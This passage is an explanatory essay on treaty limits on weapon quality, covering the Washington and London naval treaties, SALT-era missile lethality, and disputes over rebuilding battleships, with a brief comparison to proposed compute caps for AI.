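# Treaty Limits on Weapon Quality and New Weapon Types, and Their Use as Models for AI Rules

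## What it means to limit quality rather than numbers

An arms treaty can limit quantity, by capping how many weapons, launchers or total tons a state may have, or quality, by restricting a weapon's size, power or features or banning new types. Governments have agreed to both kinds of limit since the early nineteenth century. The best-known quality limits come from the naval treaties of 1922 to 1936, which capped the weight and guns of individual warships, and from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted how far each could change its nuclear missiles. People who want to write rules for artificial intelligence now face a similar choice.

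New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, worked mainly by limiting quantity. Each side could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles. Nonproliferation eLearning's *How to control*, a chapter of a European Union course, uses these ceilings as its standard example of quantity limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that in September 2025 the Kremlin offered to observe the treaty's "central quantitative restrictions" for one more year, without verification.

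The EU course uses the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 as its example of a quality limit. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether their warheads were nuclear or conventional. Missiles with a range of 400 kilometres remained legal under the treaty, as did long-range missiles on ships.

A single treaty clause can limit both the number and the quality of weapons. After the War of 1812, Britain and the United States were building enormous warships on the Great Lakes. The Rush-Bagot Agreement of 1817 limited each country to one armed vessel on Lake Ontario, of at most 100 tons and with a single 18-pound cannon. In *Arms Control and Disarmament*, an encyclopedia history, Burns records violations of the naval terms and continued fort-building around the lakes, but he ranks the agreement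 among the most successful American efforts at arms control and calls it the most enduring.

Limits on quality and limits on numbers overlap. Gessert and Cover (1976), in *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments*, a study of non-nuclear weapons for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued that no limit concerns quality alone. A ban on a new weapon sets its permitted number at zero, and a ceiling on tanks needs a definition of a tank, which is a judgement about quality. Sources therefore classify outright bans differently. The EU course treats total elimination as a quantity limit set at zero, while the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists the ban on chemical weapons under qualitative agreements. A ban on something nobody has yet built fits better among the quality limits, since there is no stock to count and the aim is to stop a design.

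### Stand-in measures

Military planners worry about how well an enemy's weapon performs, including its range, accuracy and ability to survive damage. Treaties usually limit performance indirectly, by restricting an observable feature that tends to rise with it, such as a ship's weight, the calibre (bore diameter) of its guns, the size of a missile or the number of warheads it carries.

In the late 1920s, the commission preparing the League of Nations' disarmament conference looked for formulas that would convert the effectiveness of every weapon into common terms, so that all countries could cut their forces by the same percentage and keep their relative strength. According to Gessert and Cover, this produced voluminous studies but no agreement. The commission next considered a British proposal to ban offensive weapons but allow defensive ones. This also failed, partly because of political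 in-fighting and partly because the same gun can be used for attack or defence.

The naval powers had the same trouble on a smaller scale. At Geneva in 1927, the Americans wanted a few large cruisers with 8-inch guns, while the British wanted a larger number of small ones with 6-inch guns. The two delegations accepted parity in principle but could not define it. Herbert Hoover's administration then promised a "yardstick" for comparing the fleets at the London conference of 1930, but Burns reports that it did not produce one.

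Limits set in tons and inches avoid that argument. Two admirals who disagree about a cruiser's quality can still agree on its weight, and an outsider can estimate the weight fairly well from the ship's length, beam and draught. But weight is only a proxy for fighting power, and designers who must hold it down can still improve the steel, the engines and the aiming of the guns. They also build close to the limit. Burns notes that after 1922 admirals rushed to build cruisers just below 10,000 tons, the weight above which the Washington treaty classed a warship as a capital ship, a category that covered battleships and battlecruisers. Range, the property used in the INF Treaty, is one of the few aspects of performance that negotiators can specify directly, because a missile's flight tests reveal it.

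Gessert and Cover proposed four tests for whether a control on quality can work. The controlled item must be distinctive enough that nothing outside the rule does the same job. Governments must be able to control it and be accountable for doing so. Outsiders must be able to discover violations reliably and in time, and they must have some way to respond. Stand-in measures such as weight usually do well on discovery but tend to fail on distinctiveness, because a better weapon of the same weight can do the job of a heavier one.

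### The stages at which a rule can apply

A weapon passes from research to testing, then to production and deployment, and engineers often keep modifying it for decades. A rule can apply at any of these stages. According to Dudzinsky and Digby's RAND report, *Qualitative Constraints on Conventional Armaments* (1976), the strictest rule would prohibit developing, testing, producing or deploying any system in an agreed performance category. Governments seldom go so far. Most agreements came only after deployment, because states dislike giving up a technology that may yet bring them an advantage. According to Nonproliferation eLearning, the only surviving treaty that prohibited weapons before they were deployed is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans the deployment of weapons of mass destruction in space.

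Research is the hardest stage to monitor, since it takes place indoors and much of it looks the same whether or not it leads to a weapon. In the 1920s outsiders relied on fragmentary sources such as trade journals and company reports. The American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament Conclusion* describes how the Allies learned in the middle of that decade, from the telephone book of the German military headquarters, that Germany was evading the Versailles Treaty's ban on a general staff. The book listed the headquarters' offices and their functions. Satellites later revealed little about work inside laboratories. Gessert and Cover rated limits on research low for both desirability and feasibility. They also saw a political obstacle, because governments often won domestic support for ceilings on numbers, including SALT, by promising to maintain or even increase research.

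Weapons tests are easier to monitor when the weapon needs a lot of room. A machine gun can be tested on an indoor range, but a long-range missile has to fly hundreds or thousands of kilometres. By the 1970s each superpower could track the other's launches by satellite and radar. Well-placed listening posts could also record the engine and guidance readings that a missile under test radios back to its engineers. Diplomats called the satellites, radars and listening posts that a state used to check compliance its "national technical means". The signals helped analysts estimate a missile's size and the load it carried, which made rules about such features practicable. Gessert and Cover therefore thought it feasible to cap the number of missile firings per year and confine them to specified ranges, but they doubted that the same rule would work for smaller weapons. The nearest equivalent in the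 1920s was a new warship's sea trials, about which naval attachés (naval officers posted to embassies abroad) gathered what information they could.

Deployment is much easier to observe. A battleship took years to build, in a yard that thousands of people walked past. Under the 1922 treaty, each government had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement capital ship and declare the ship's weight and main dimensions, which attachés could compare with the hull. Fifty years later, governments could do much of this checking with satellite cameras. In *Science and society test VIII*, a set of worked problems from the early 1980s, the physicist David Hafemeister calculated that a satellite 150 kilometres up, with a lens of 3 metres' focal length and film that resolved 3 thousandths of a millimetre, could pick out an object about 15 centimetres across, which is more than enough to count missile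 silos. President Lyndon Johnson justified the cost of the American space programme in 1967 by saying, "I know how many missiles the enemy has." Photographs could not show him how accurate those missiles were.

Modification is the easiest stage to overlook because the weapon has already been counted. When the US Navy extended the service life of the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles, it also added a new fuze. Kristensen, in *Warhead “Super-Fuze” Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force*, reported that the fuze dramatically raised the warhead's ability to destroy hardened targets such as Russian missile silos. Bonk (2017), introducing an article by Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol, quoted their estimate that the killing power of existing American ballistic missiles had roughly tripled. New START was in force at the time, but the new fuze did not change the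 number of warheads an inspector would have counted.

### What a ceiling on launchers leaves free

Nuclear missiles show more exactly how much a ceiling on numbers can miss. A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts most of the way to its target. Long-range ones launched from land are called intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), and those launched from submarines are called SLBMs. The United States began fitting missiles with MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union soon followed. MIRVs are multiple re-entry vehicles on one missile, each of which carries a warhead back through the atmosphere to its own target. The targets that most worried planners were the other side's ICBMs, which sat in underground silos hardened against blast.

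Whether a warhead destroys a silo depends on its explosive yield, its accuracy and the strength of the silo. Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle within which half the warheads land. Close to a nuclear explosion the blast pressure rises in proportion to the yield and falls with the cube of the distance. A silo of a given strength therefore fails if the explosion comes within a radius proportional to the cube root of the yield, and the area of that deadly circle grows as the yield to the power of two-thirds. The area over which the warheads scatter grows as the square of the CEP. Dividing the first area by the second gives the lethality parameter:

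K = Y^(2/3) / CEP^2

Here Y is the yield in megatons and CEP is in nautical miles. Hafemeister says witnesses at the US Senate hearings on the SALT II treaty used K to compare American and Soviet missiles. *Evaluation of Terminally Guided Reentry Vehicle Effectiveness Against Undefended Hard Targets* (Auclair, 1982), a US Air Force thesis, gives the same ratio as the general definition of the ability to destroy hard targets. Auclair measures CEP in thousands of feet, so his values are on a different scale from Hafemeister's.

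K depends more on accuracy than on yield. Halving the CEP multiplies K by four, while getting the same gain from yield requires multiplying the yield by eight, since 8^(2/3) is 4. Hafemeister puts American accuracy at about 5 miles in 1954 and a quarter of a mile in 1970. That 20-fold improvement would have allowed the same mission with a yield 8,000 times smaller. Actual yields fell by a factor of only about 100, from 9 megatons to between 50 and 335 kilotons, which he attributes to harder silos and a wish for greater certainty. Smaller warheads in turn made MIRVs possible. Ten warheads that share the yield of one large one can also destroy about 2.15 times the area, so a cap on total yield would not fully limit destructive power either.

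To rate a whole class of missiles, analysts multiplied K by the number of warheads on each missile and by the number of missiles. A ceiling on launchers limits only the number of missiles.

Hafemeister works through an attack on the 1,000 American Minuteman ICBMs by the Soviet SS-18, a large missile with ten warheads. He gives each warhead 0.75 megatons and a CEP of 0.15 nautical miles, an accuracy he expected for about 1985, which makes K equal to 36.7. The chance that one warhead destroys a silo is then

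P = 1 − e^(−K / (0.22 H^(2/3)))

where H is the pressure the silo can withstand, here 2,000 pounds per square inch. P comes to 65 percent. Allow for missiles that fail, on the assumption that 80 to 90 percent work, and send two warheads to each silo, and between 170 and 230 Minutemen survive. Now halve the CEP in the same equations and change nothing else. Roughly 13 to 45 survive, with no additional launcher or warhead on the Soviet side. Small changes follow the same pattern: in Hafemeister's example a 10 percent cut in CEP raises the chance of a kill by 11.3 percent, and a 10 percent increase in yield raises it by 3.8 percent.

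These figures are more useful for judging which weapon qualities matter than for forecasting a war. Hafemeister warned that K can mislead, because even an extremely lethal warhead destroys at most one silo. Debris from one explosion can wreck the next warhead to arrive, nobody had flown missiles over the North Pole to check for errors in the gravity data, and no attacker could rehearse the timing. Submarines and bombers would survive in any case, but none of this changes the relative weight of accuracy and yield.

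Analysts at the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment took such growth for granted. In an appendix reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, they assumed that both superpowers would generally stay within the SALT II limits and that the United States would finish improving the yield and accuracy of the Minuteman III. They also noted that Western estimates of Soviet missiles' capabilities differed, which hints at why negotiators did not simply cap accuracy. Improvements in accuracy have since made some non-nuclear weapons relevant too. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, rates accurate conventional cruise missiles, which a ceiling on nuclear warheads does not cover, as comparable to nuclear ballistic missiles against silos.

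Some proposals for regulating artificial intelligence would legally limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. This limit, known as a compute cap, applies to an input. Better methods, known as algorithmic progress, let the same training compute produce a more capable model, much as better guidance let each launcher destroy more. Some proposals would therefore restrict algorithms as well as computing power.

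## The Washington Naval Treaty's limits on new ships, 1922

On 6 February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty at Washington that capped the total weight of their battle fleets and the size of each new warship. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924) prints the full text. Article V limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons, and Article VI limited their guns to a calibre of 16 inches. Articles XI and XII limited smaller warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Aircraft carriers, which were still experimental, had separate rules.

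| Type of ship | Heaviest new ship (tons) | Largest gun | Total for US and Britain, each (tons) | Total for Japan (tons) | Total for France and Italy, each (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 35,000 | 16 inches | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers | 27,000 (two ships of up to 33,000 each) | 8 inches | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 |
| Other warships | 10,000 | 8 inches | none | none | none |

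Each navy's total tonnage limit was a multiple of the 35,000-ton limit on a single ship. The American and British totals of 525,000 tons each allowed exactly fifteen ships of that size, Japan's 315,000 allowed nine, and the French and Italian totals of 175,000 each allowed five. Without the single-ship limit, a navy with 525,000 tons could have built ten ships of 52,500 tons, and without the total it could have built as many 35,000-ton ships as it could afford. The treaty's replacement tables listed future American, British and Japanese ships by letter, at 35,000 tons each, and the three fleets were to reach fifteen, fifteen and nine ships by 1942. France and Italy reserved the right to divide their allowances differently, as long as no ship exceeded 35,000 tons.

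The powers agreed to start building almost no capital ships for ten years and to replace existing ones only when they were about twenty years old, though they could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against aircraft and submarines to an old ship. The limits on new ships also applied to those that a signatory's yards built for foreign customers. Ships already afloat were exempt from these limits, so Britain kept the battlecruiser Hood, which the treaty listed at 41,200 tons.

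### Where the numbers came from

The US Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference in November 1921 with a plan to stop all capital ship construction at once. According to a lecture on the US Navy's advisory board, *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, American naval officers had proposed that the major powers go on completing ships until the American and British battle fleets reached a million tons each. Hughes instead based the limits on the fleets roughly as they stood, so the treaty's totals are close to the tonnage each country already had. The American ships on the treaty's list came to 500,650 tons.

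The limit of 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns per ship allowed new ships to be slightly larger than the best that the United States and Japan already had in service. The American Maryland, at 32,600 tons, and the Japanese Nagato, at 33,800, both carried 16-inch guns. The limit ruled out the much larger ships that American and Japanese yards had begun.

Hughes first proposed that each of the three leading navies keep one ship whose design drew on the Battle of Jutland in 1916. Japan would have kept Nagato, but it refused to give up her sister Mutsu. According to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on a naval history blog, Mutsu had entered service a few weeks earlier, and donations from schoolchildren had paid for much of her. The Americans then insisted on finishing two more ships of the Maryland type. The British had nothing comparable except Hood, and Arthur Balfour,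 who led their delegation, argued that her designers had started before Jutland and only altered her afterwards.

Balfour asked to build two ships of a new and much larger British design, the G3. Navy General Board, a naval history site, recounts the argument from the notes of Maurice Hankey, the only other person present when Hughes, Balfour and the Japanese delegate Kato Tomosaburo met at Hughes's house. Kato was willing to accept the G3s. Hughes was not, because such large ships would upset the parity he wanted between the American and British fleets, and he insisted on 35,000 tons. On 14 December Balfour agreed to two ships of that size and offered to scrap four older ones in exchange. In May 1922 a member of the House of Commons asked whether the government could postpone the two new ships. According to Hansard (1922), the official record of Parliament, Austen Chamberlain replied that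 Japan's retention of Mutsu had left Britain no alternative if the agreed ratios were to survive.

Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. The dispute became so heated that the delegates dropped any total for smaller ships and limited only the size and guns of each one. Naval Gazing traces this limit to the British Hawkins class, large cruisers built for long voyages. The match is only approximate, because those ships had 7.5-inch guns. A British diplomatic note of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, gives that calibre for Effingham, one of the class. The Americans had their own reason to like the slightly higher 8-inch limit. GlobalSecurity's *Treaty Cruiser* reports that the US Navy had already spent two years designing 10,000-ton cruisers with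 8-inch guns and had decided that, given the distances in the Pacific, nothing smaller was worth building.

To save money, the treaty let a navy build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons from half-built battlecruisers or battleships that it would otherwise have had to scrap, and the Americans and Japanese both did so. A limit on the number of larger guns stopped navies from putting a flight deck on a battleship and calling it a carrier. The treaty's definition covered only carriers above 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count against a country's carrier total until the London treaty of 1930 included them.

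### Why the delegates invented standard displacement

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship and everything aboard. That weight changes as the ship uses fuel, food and ammunition, and in 1921 each navy had its own convention for what to include. *Smaller Navies* (Taranaki Daily News, 1921) carried the official announcement of the Mutsu compromise, which gave the displacement of the new British ships as 35,000 "legend" tons by British measurement, or 37,000 by American calculation. A 35,000-ton limit therefore meant little without a common way of measuring displacement.

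The obvious solution was to weigh each ship with a fixed share of its fuel and supplies aboard, perhaps all or half. The Americans objected that this would put them at a disadvantage, because their ships had to cross the Pacific and needed far more fuel than, for example, Italian ships that stayed in the Mediterranean. Under a limit of 35,000 tons with full tanks, an American ship that needed 5,000 tons of fuel would have 30,000 tons left for hull, engines, armour and guns, while an Italian ship that needed 2,000 tons of fuel would have 33,000.

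The delegates therefore defined standard displacement as the weight of a ship "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea", with its ammunition, provisions and stores, "but without fuel or reserve feed water on board". (Feed water is the fresh water that supplies the boilers.) They also fixed the ton at 2,240 pounds. Long-range ships were still at some disadvantage, since a hull big enough to hold the extra fuel weighs more even when its tanks are empty, but the disadvantage was much smaller than if the fuel had counted.

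The new measure did not apply to every ship. Completed vessels kept the tonnage their own navies had assigned them, so the treaty's lists mixed old national figures with the new standard, and comparisons between old and new fleets used slightly different tons. In 1929 a member of the House of Commons pointed out that remeasuring pre-war ships would considerably reduce their recorded tonnage. Cuthbert Headlam answered for the Admiralty that the method could be applied to ships of every type, and cited the clause that left completed ships with their old ratings (Hansard, 1929).

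### Nelson and Rodney

The two new ships that the treaty allowed Britain to build became HMS Nelson and HMS Rodney. They were the only capital ships that any signatory designed and laid down under the 1922 rules during the 1920s, and they show how a fixed weight limit affects a ship's design.

Britain started from the G3, a battlecruiser design of about 48,000 tons with nine 16-inch guns, an armour belt up to 14 inches thick and a speed of 31 knots or more. To meet the treaty limit, designers had to cut some 13,000 tons, mainly from the guns, armour or engines. They kept the 14-inch belt and all nine guns, one more than Maryland or Nagato carried, and mostly gave up speed. The resulting ships, Nelson and Rodney, could make about 23 knots.

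Speed was the most demanding feature because the power needed to drive a hull rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Pushing the same hull from 23 knots to 31 takes about two and a half times the power, and correspondingly more boilers, turbines and protected space. The G3 would have needed about 160,000 horsepower, while Nelson needed only 45,000. At 23 knots, Nelson could still keep up with the American battle line, where no ship could exceed 21 knots, according to the student history site StMU Research Scholars.

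The designers saved armour by putting all three main turrets, with three guns each, ahead of the bridge. This kept the magazines close together, so the thickest plating had less of the hull to cover, but the big guns could not fire directly astern. The builders controlled the weight so closely that both ships, completed in 1927, were more than a thousand tons under the treaty limit.

Hood combined armour with eight 15-inch guns and a speed of about 31 knots, which put her more than 6,000 tons over the new limit. The limit forced Nelson's designers to choose which of these qualities to keep, but it did not make her a weak ship. An opponent who preferred speed could have used the same 35,000 tons quite differently.

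Several larger designs were never built. Britain cancelled its four G3s, whose loss counted among its sacrifices at the conference. According to Navy General Board, historians agree that the government had confirmed the orders only a few weeks earlier, as bargaining counters, and that the Treasury never meant to pay for them. The N3, a still more heavily armed battleship, was never ordered. Warshipsresearch (2016) gives it about 49,300 tons and nine 18-inch guns. The blog wrongly identifies the four ships on order as N3s, but an Admiralty minister described them as battlecruisers (Hansard, 1921), which fits the G3.

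American and Japanese losses were more concrete, because construction had already begun. The treaty's scrapping schedule lists thirteen unfinished American vessels, including six battleships of the South Dakota class and six battlecruisers of the Lexington class, each about 43,000 tons. Japan gave up six ships under construction and eight more it had planned. Two of the American hulls, Lexington and Saratoga, became carriers, as did Japan's Akagi and Kaga.

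### Cruisers grow to the ceiling

Before 1922 most navies were building light cruisers with 6-inch guns, since the First World War had seemed to favour small fast cruisers and very large battlecruisers over anything in between. *Treaty Cruisers*, a 1931 article in the U.S. Naval Institute's journal, argued that the Washington conference created the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns as "a type no navy could subsequently afford to be without", although European experience in the war gave no reason to build it. By 1931 there were about seventy such cruisers.

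The article argued that the ships could not catch a 33-knot light cruiser or survive against a battle line, and that at shorter ranges a cruiser with 6-inch guns could fire two to three times as many shots a minute. Carriers would need 8-inch guns and destroyers would need to grow in response, so the treaty would increase spending on classes it had barely limited. The article concluded that navies built the ships anyway because they were the most powerful allowed in their class and because other navies had them.

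This slightly overstates the treaty's role. The American navy wanted such a cruiser before the conference met, and the article itself conceded that American needs differed from European ones. The limit had a larger effect on other navies. Once one navy built to it, a 7,000-ton cruiser looked likely to lose, and admirals had no reason to build small because the treaty didn't cap total cruiser tonnage. The first American class, the Pensacolas, carried ten 8-inch guns, made 32 knots and displaced just under 10,000 tons. GlobalSecurity describes the limit as both an upper and a lower bound on cruiser design.

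Capital ships had the same tendency, though the building holiday hid it for a time. The replacement tables were based on every new American, British and Japanese ship being the maximum size. At the 1927 Geneva conference, Britain proposed lowering that maximum to 30,000 tons (Hansard, 1927), but the conference ended without a treaty.

### How well each ceiling held in the 1920s

No signatory gave a new ship a gun above the treaty's calibre limits during the decade. The closest to an exception were Nagato and Mutsu, which predated the treaty. Their guns had a bore of 41 centimetres, slightly over 16 inches, and Japan relisted them as 40-centimetre weapons. A calibre limit is hard to exceed by a small amount because a larger bore requires a new gun, new shells and usually a new turret, and the result is visible on deck. The capital ship limit was also little tested, since only Nelson and Rodney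 were built under it in that period.

Countries followed the weight limits less consistently. Nelson, Rodney and the first American cruisers were under their limits, but the carriers Lexington and Saratoga were over theirs. According to Naval Gazing, the navy could not make them effective carriers on 33,000 tons, so it claimed the extra 3,000 tons that the treaty allowed for protecting existing ships. For most of their careers, official lists gave them as 33,000-ton ships, with a note, though they displaced 36,000. The navy strained the text of the treaty, but did so openly. Japan went further and built some cruisers heavier than it declared, with the worst cases in the 1930s.

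Outsiders were slow to notice the cheating. In January 1931, the Admiralty told the House of Commons that it had no reason to suppose any signatory was leaving war stores out of its figures (Hansard, 1931). That answer is evidence only of what London had detected. In a comment below his article, Naval Gazing's author estimated that a navy could report a false draught, the depth of the hull below the waterline, and hide perhaps 30 percent of excess weight before the cheating became obvious. Ships also gain weight in small steps during construction. No ship ever sailed in the exact condition that standard displacement described, so an attaché could not simply check the declared figure against a ship at sea.

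### The 1930 division of cruisers by calibre

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set the limits on total cruiser tonnage that the 1922 treaty lacked, but only for the United States, Britain and Japan. It put cruisers with a gun above 6.1 inches in one category and the rest in another. The first category was limited in number as well as tonnage: eighteen ships for the United States, fifteen for Britain and twelve for Japan. The American allowance of 180,000 tons works out at exactly 10,000 tons a ship, so the negotiators had accepted the 1922 ceiling as the normal size.

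The treaty also let the United States build 15,166 tons of cruisers with smaller guns in place of each of its last three 8-inch cruisers. The negotiators had failed to agree on a general yardstick for comparing fleets, but for these three ships they settled on a rate of about one and a half tons of light cruiser per ton of heavy cruiser.

The 10,000-ton ceiling still applied in both categories, and navies soon built large cruisers with many 6-inch guns. Japan designed its Mogami class with 6.1-inch guns. According to a reader comment on Naval Gazing's article, the turret rings were the same size as those for Japan's 8-inch mountings. After the treaties lapsed, Japan replaced the guns with 8-inch ones.

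## Rebuilding old battleships under the Washington treaty

The building holiday left the main navies with battleships designed before or during the First World War and almost no right to replace them until 1931, a date the London treaty of 1930 moved to 1936. A navy that wanted a stronger battle fleet had to improve the ships it had. The Washington delegates expected this, and in one paragraph of the treaty's replacement rules (Chapter II, Part 3, Section I(d)) they tried to limit such changes.

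### The reconstruction clause

The Washington treaty, in the text that the Foreign Office printed, barred governments from reconstructing the capital ships and carriers they kept, except to provide "means of defence against air and submarine attack". They could add thicker deck armour against bombs, and a bulge or blister, a compartment along the outside of the hull that sets off a torpedo at some distance from the ship's vital parts. These additions could increase a ship's displacement by at most 3,000 tons, which was about 9 percent for the American Maryland and nearly 14 percent for the smaller Florida.

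The clause also banned changes to the side armour and to the calibre, number and general type of mounting of the main guns, whatever the purpose of the work, with two exceptions. France and Italy, whose battleships carried nothing larger than 13.4-inch guns, could thicken their ships' armour and increase the calibre of the guns to as much as 16 inches, within the 3,000-ton limit. Britain could finish its suspended work on the armour of the battlecruiser Renown.

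The clause did not mention engines, boilers, fuel, shells, aircraft or fire control (the instruments that aim the guns). The delegates had not forgotten them, since the rules for scrapping a ship in the same chapter required a navy to remove or destroy its machinery, fire-control instruments, range-finders and aviation gear, among other things.

Governments could therefore read the paragraph in two ways. On a strict reading, the opening ban covered any major work that did not protect against aircraft or submarines, so faster engines were illegal. On a loose reading, the delegates had listed the changes that mattered and left the rest to ordinary refitting. The treaty did not define "reconstructed" or set up a body to decide which reading was right. The article that froze naval bases in the Pacific expressly allowed customary repair and replacement of worn-out equipment. The reconstruction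 clause had no such sentence, although any ship kept for twenty years would need new boilers.

The permitted work was also hard to confine to its stated purpose. According to Naval Gazing, the delegates apparently did not realise that thicker decks fitted against bombs would also protect against battleships' long-range shells, which fall steeply and hit the deck instead of the side.

### The dispute over gun elevation

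A gun fires farther when its crew can raise the barrel higher. Without air resistance, the range would be

R = v² sin(2θ) / g

where v is the speed of the shell as it leaves the gun, θ the angle of the barrel and g the acceleration due to gravity. Going from 15 to 30 degrees raises sin(2θ) from 0.50 to 0.87, a gain of 73 percent. Air resistance changes the figure but the gain is still large. Designers before the war had seen little use for high angles, because lookouts could not see where such distant shells fell. By the 1920s aircraft could report the splashes, and thirteen older American battleships could not make use of this.

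Raising the guns' elevation meant altering the mounting, but arguably not its "general type". In December 1922, American naval officers told a Senate committee that modernisation would soon give the British fleet a range of 30,000 yards, against 20,000 for their own, according to a cable report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. They estimated that bringing American ships to the same standard would cost 60 million dollars. Navy Secretary Edwin Denby told the House Naval Affairs Committee that Britain had already raised its guns' elevation, and Secretary of State Hughes repeated this in a speech.

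The claim was false. Papers Past's *Naval Gun Elevations* reprints the correction Hughes issued after Britain protested in 1923. Britain had assured him that it had not changed the elevation of the turret guns on any capital ship since the ship entered service. American officials then put the British advantage at 3,000 yards. In January 1925 Denby's successor, Curtis Wilbur, put it at about 1,500 yards. The estimated gap had shrunk by 85 percent in two years, although neither navy had raised its guns in that time.

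A difference of a few thousand yards could still matter, because a battle line fights at the range of its shortest-ranged ship. According to an American naval report printed in Time magazine, Britain could bring twenty capital ships into action at either 21,000 or 23,000 yards, while the United States could bring eighteen at the shorter range and ten at the longer.

The US Navy wanted to increase the elevation of the guns on the thirteen ships, and Congress had set aside $6.5 million for the work. Admiral Robert Coontz, who commanded the US fleet, argued that the ships also needed modern machinery to be of adequate value in war, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Great Britain* (1924). The State Department did not think the treaty forbade higher elevation. But Hughes feared that other countries would copy the change and defeat the treaty's spirit, according to Papers Past's *Gun Elevations*.

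Britain took the strict view. In July 1924 a member of the House of Commons asked whether the government had told any signatory that altering the elevation of capital ships' guns, or spending money on increasing "their radius of action", would breach the treaty. The minister, Arthur Ponsonby, replied that Britain had told the United States and was about to tell Japan (Hansard, 1924). Radius of action normally means how far a ship can steam, so Britain may also have objected to changes to engines and fuel, though Ponsonby did not answer the two parts of the question separately.

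Papers Past's *The American Navy* summarises a letter Hughes sent to Congress in January 1925. Britain considered higher gun elevation a major alteration and therefore illegal, while Japan considered it minor and legal. Hughes agreed with Japan on the law but warned that the work might revive the naval competition the treaty was meant to end. Wilbur declined to recommend it because of the cost. When a congressman asked how the American fleet could equal the British one if it was slower and had a shorter range, Wilbur replied that the treaty ratio applied to tonnage.

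President Calvin Coolidge thought the legal question secondary. Coolidge (1925), in *Excerpts of the President's News Conference*, told reporters that arms limitation would last only "by reason of a public sentiment that exists in the country", and that raising the guns would weaken that sentiment. The $8 million cost did not trouble him much. Because his objection was about policy, a later president could reverse his position without reinterpreting the treaty.

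Later accounts have muddled the dispute. Naval Gazing reports that the Americans at first thought the clause banned higher elevation and the British did not, the reverse of what Ponsonby and Hughes said at the time. Even Hughes's successor, Frank Kellogg, denied at the end of 1927 that Britain had objected, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Elevation of Guns* (1928). Both countries later treated the change as legal. NavWeaps describes how the Admiralty, unable to replace its ageing battleships under the treaties, modernised them in the 1930s and increased the maximum elevation of their 15-inch guns.

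### Lexington and Saratoga

The United States also used the reconstruction clause to build larger ships. On 17 February 1922, eleven days after the signing, the navy's General Board, its planning body, issued requirements for converting the battlecruisers Lexington and Saratoga into carriers. The Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* reproduces a preliminary design dated the next day. The finished carriers were 3,000 tons over Article IX's limit for conversions, and the navy justified the excess under the clause.

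The wording gave this argument some support, since the clause covered carriers as well as capital ships and referred to "existing tonnage", and the two hulls existed. But the clause dealt with ships a navy had retained, and the treaty required the Americans to scrap these two unless they converted them. It is also odd to speak of reconstructing an unfinished ship. On the more natural reading, Article IX had already set the maximum for this kind of conversion.

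The interpretation also gave the United States 6,000 extra tons for new carriers, although the delegates had written the provision for old battleships. The navy counted the two ships as 66,000 tons of its 135,000-ton carrier allowance, leaving 69,000 tons for others. At their real weight, they would have left 63,000.

### Two rebuilds in numbers

Italy and Japan made more use of the clause's omissions than any other country. The table compares the Italian battleship Conte di Cavour and the Japanese battlecruiser Kongo before and after their rebuilds. The 1922 weights come from the treaty, with the Italian figure converted from metric tons. The later weights are the commonly cited figures for standard displacement.

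| Ship | Year | Weight (tons) | Speed (knots) | Engine power (horsepower) | Main guns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conte di Cavour | 1922 | 22,100 | about 22 | 31,000 | thirteen of 305 mm |
| Conte di Cavour | 1937 | about 26,100 | 27 | 75,000 | ten of 320 mm |
| Kongo | 1922 | 27,500 | 27.5 | 64,000 | eight of 356 mm |
| Kongo | 1931 | about 29,300 | 26 | 64,000 | eight of 356 mm |
| Kongo | 1937 | about 32,000 | 30 | 136,000 | eight of 356 mm |

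Italy rebuilt Conte di Cavour and her sister Giulio Cesare between 1933 and 1937. Haze Gray's *World Battleships List*, a reference site, records that the yard installed new machinery, lengthened the bow and removed the centre turret. According to *Battleships Class Caio Duilio*, an Italian naval history page, only the hull and side armour of the original ships survived.

The Italians also enlarged the guns without making new ones. According to NavWeaps, workshops bored out each 12-inch barrel to remove its inner tube, and apparently some of the wire wound around it, then shrank the rest onto a new tube with a bore of 320 millimetres. A shell of the same shape weighs about 15 percent more at that calibre. Since the ship now had ten guns instead of thirteen, the weight of shell in a full salvo still fell by about a tenth, which Italy accepted in exchange for five knots of extra speed.

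The treaty permitted some of this. Italy's exception covered the larger calibre but not a change in the number of guns, so on a literal reading even removing three guns was illegal. The exception did not mention speed, and new engines gave no direct protection against aircraft or submarines. With the 3,000-ton allowance, the ship could have weighed about 25,100 tons, roughly a thousand less than it did when finished. That comparison is rough, because the 1922 figure used Italy's own way of measuring, and the clause limited only the weight added by bulges and deck armour.

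Japan rebuilt its Kongo class twice. Kongo's own first rebuild, finished in 1931, was close to what the delegates had intended. Japanese yards added bulges and deck armour and replaced the boilers. The ship became heavier and wider and lost about a knot and a half of speed, but she stayed within the 30,500 tons that the clause allowed. The yards also raised the guns' maximum elevation, which Japan considered a minor alteration.

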